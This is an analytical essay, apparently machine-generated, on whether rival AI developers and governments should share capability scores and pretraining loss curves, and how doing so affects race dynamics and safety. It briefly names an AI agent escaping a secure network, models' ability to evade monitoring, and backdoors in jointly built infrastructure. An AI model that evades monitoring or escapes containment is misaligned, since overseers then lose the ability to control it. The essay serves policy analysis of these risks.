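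Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, which show a change of pace that outsiders could not have measured. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

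Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. This could help rivals worried about a race, because two developers could show each other that they had slowed down without revealing which of them was ahead or how close they were. But the curves could also alarm a laggard that already knew it was behind, by showing that the leader was speeding up. Such news can prompt a preventive attack.

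The bigger problem is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and teach the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several models, with capability measured on an Anthropic index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
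|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points higher in capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but is less capable. A rival that saw only these losses would miss most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3 and rank GPT-4.5 first.

Kaplan has two further objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly say that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would hide its ability. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing. Kaplan also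 worries that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A rival could learn about danger and pace from the last two without seeing how the developers rank in overall ability. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A government could ask a rival for similar figures, but it would need some way to check them.

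### Four ways the truth could surprise both sides

The effect of reliable scores would depend on the size of the gap and on what each side already believed. The table shows how correcting a mistaken belief shared by both sides would probably affect the three main dangers.

| True gap | Danger of attack | Safety cuts | Faster work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, and wider than believed | Lower in ordinary disputes, higher if the laggard fears domination | Leader takes more care | Leader can relax; laggard gives up or makes an all-out effort |
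| Wide, but narrower than believed | Laggard less desperate but bolder | Leader takes less care | Both have more reason to hurry |
| Narrow, but wider than believed | Little change | Leader takes slightly more care | Little change |
| Narrow, and narrower than believed | Laggard less fearful; leader tempted to act while still ahead | Leader takes less care | Both hurry |

If the results show a wide gap, and one wider than believed, the leader learns that it has time for more testing. The laggard learns that it would probably lose a confrontation, so it should accept worse terms in a dispute over something the two can divide. But the laggard may also conclude that the leader will soon be able to dominate it, so the leader should offer guarantees before it reveals its scores. The leader also has less reason to share discoveries with a rival that cannot catch up.

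When a wide gap turns out to be narrower than believed, the laggard has less reason to attack out of desperation and more reason to think it can catch up. It may also ask for more in negotiations. The leader still has a comfortable lead, but may tighten export controls to protect it.

If the leader and the laggard thought they were level and shared results show that the leader is slightly ahead, neither learns much that should change its plans, though the laggard may still find it humiliating to be officially second.

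Shared results would alarm a leader most if they showed that its lead was narrow when it had thought it was wide. Its rival could soon overtake it, which makes the leader the declining side in models of preventive war. It may be tempted to sabotage the rival's data centres or cut off its chip supply while it still has the advantage. The laggard has less to fear from waiting, but it also sees that a little extra speed could win the race.

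Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much safety might change. The next table shows numerical solutions of the model for gaps of different sizes, assuming decisiveness m = 5 and enmity e = 0.9. The first number in each cell is the result when both sides act on the mistaken gap, and the second is the result once they know the true gap.

| Believed gap | True gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner's average safety |
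|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99, 0.83 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.72, 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.43, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.46 |

In the last row, the leader becomes less careful when it learns how close its rival is, but the winner is no less careful on average. When the leader overrates its lead, it takes so many precautions that the less careful laggard wins 64 per cent of the time. Once both know the true gap, the leader is more likely to win.

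Revealing a narrow gap does much more harm if each side had thought it was well ahead. If both believe they lead by 0.4, both choose safety of 0.63. When they learn that the gap is only 0.1, the winner's average safety falls to 0.45. The drop is similar to the one for close rivals that know only their own capability. This danger is probably greater between leading American companies, several of which could believe they have the best unreleased model, than between the United States and China, which mostly agree about which country is ahead.

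A real exchange could also produce several of these surprises. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show a narrow gap in mathematics and a wide one in hacking. If the United States included unreleased models, China might learn that it was even further behind in hacking than the published tests suggest. That would matter most for the danger of attack, because states could use hacking against each other immediately.

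### Ways to share less

Governments do not have to choose between full disclosure and silence. The table compares five designs.

| What the governments share | What rivals learn about the gap | What else could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | Its size in each subject | Where each side is weak, and which abilities are possible |
| Pass or fail against a danger threshold | Whether each side is above one line | When each side crosses the line |
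| Safety methods and incidents | Little directly | Ways to get more out of a model, and what a model did in an accident |
| Scores after a delay | Its size in the past | Past pace, and so a guess at the present |
| A joint finding by a neutral evaluator | Only what the finding reveals | Everything the evaluator saw, if its records leak |

Sharing full scores corrects mistakes about relative capabilities best, but it also gives a laggard a list of goals. If the governments exchanged the test questions too, developers could train on them, and later scores would measure ability less reliably. Questions about biological or nuclear weapons could also be dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluations of AI abilities in these areas involve sensitive national-security information.

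A pass or fail result reveals less than a full score and can mislead. Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100. A leader that scores 70 learns that its rival has passed, but not that the rival scored 65. If the leader assumes every passing score is equally likely, it will put the chance that it is behind at 75 per cent. The full score would have shown that it was five points ahead. A small improvement that crosses the threshold can also cause a diplomatic crisis. The main advantage of a threshold is that governments could agree in advance what a developer must do after crossing it, such as adding safeguards before release.

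Sharing only safety methods and incidents is closest to what the United States and China are discussing. It can prevent accidents without an official ranking of the two countries, and confidential reports are less likely than public warnings to make a rival speed up. But an incident report can still reveal a capability. If a government reports that an AI agent escaped from a secure network, its rival learns that the government's agents can do this. If no reports arrive, the other side cannot tell whether nothing has happened or its rival is hiding something. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

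Publishing scores late protects a leader's newest work, but a rival can still estimate the current score if the leader improves at a steady rate. If scores come out six months late and the leader normally gains 50 points a month, the rival can add 300 points to the old score. If the leader gained 100 points a month over that period instead, the estimate will be 300 points too low. Delayed scores therefore hide the changes in speed that matter for pacing, which depends on detecting them quickly. They are better suited to checking whether a rival's earlier statements were true.

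A neutral evaluator could see both sides' scores and publish only a joint conclusion. Announcing only wide gaps, which make a leader more careful, would not hide narrow ones if both sides knew the rule, because they would take silence as proof that the gap was narrow. The evaluator would do better to report on something other than the gap, such as whether both sides had kept to an agreed pace.

It would also be hard to find an evaluator that both governments trusted with their secrets. Britain's institute tested Kimi K3 together with the American government, so China may not consider it neutral. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that even an evaluator with extensive access may be unable to publish its best evidence. The governments might therefore start by developing the tests together and running them separately. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and research on verification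 especially suitable for cooperation between rivals, though they warn that a hostile partner could insert a backdoor into jointly built infrastructure.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Those aims would not require countries to publish capability scores, so the compact could avoid much of the harm from revealing a narrow gap between the leader and the laggard. But it would not correct mistaken beliefs about the gap unless the independent checks covered capability.

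American support is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Incident reporting may be the easiest part of the compact for both governments to accept, because they have already agreed to a channel for it. Independent checks would require each government to let outsiders see what its companies have not released.
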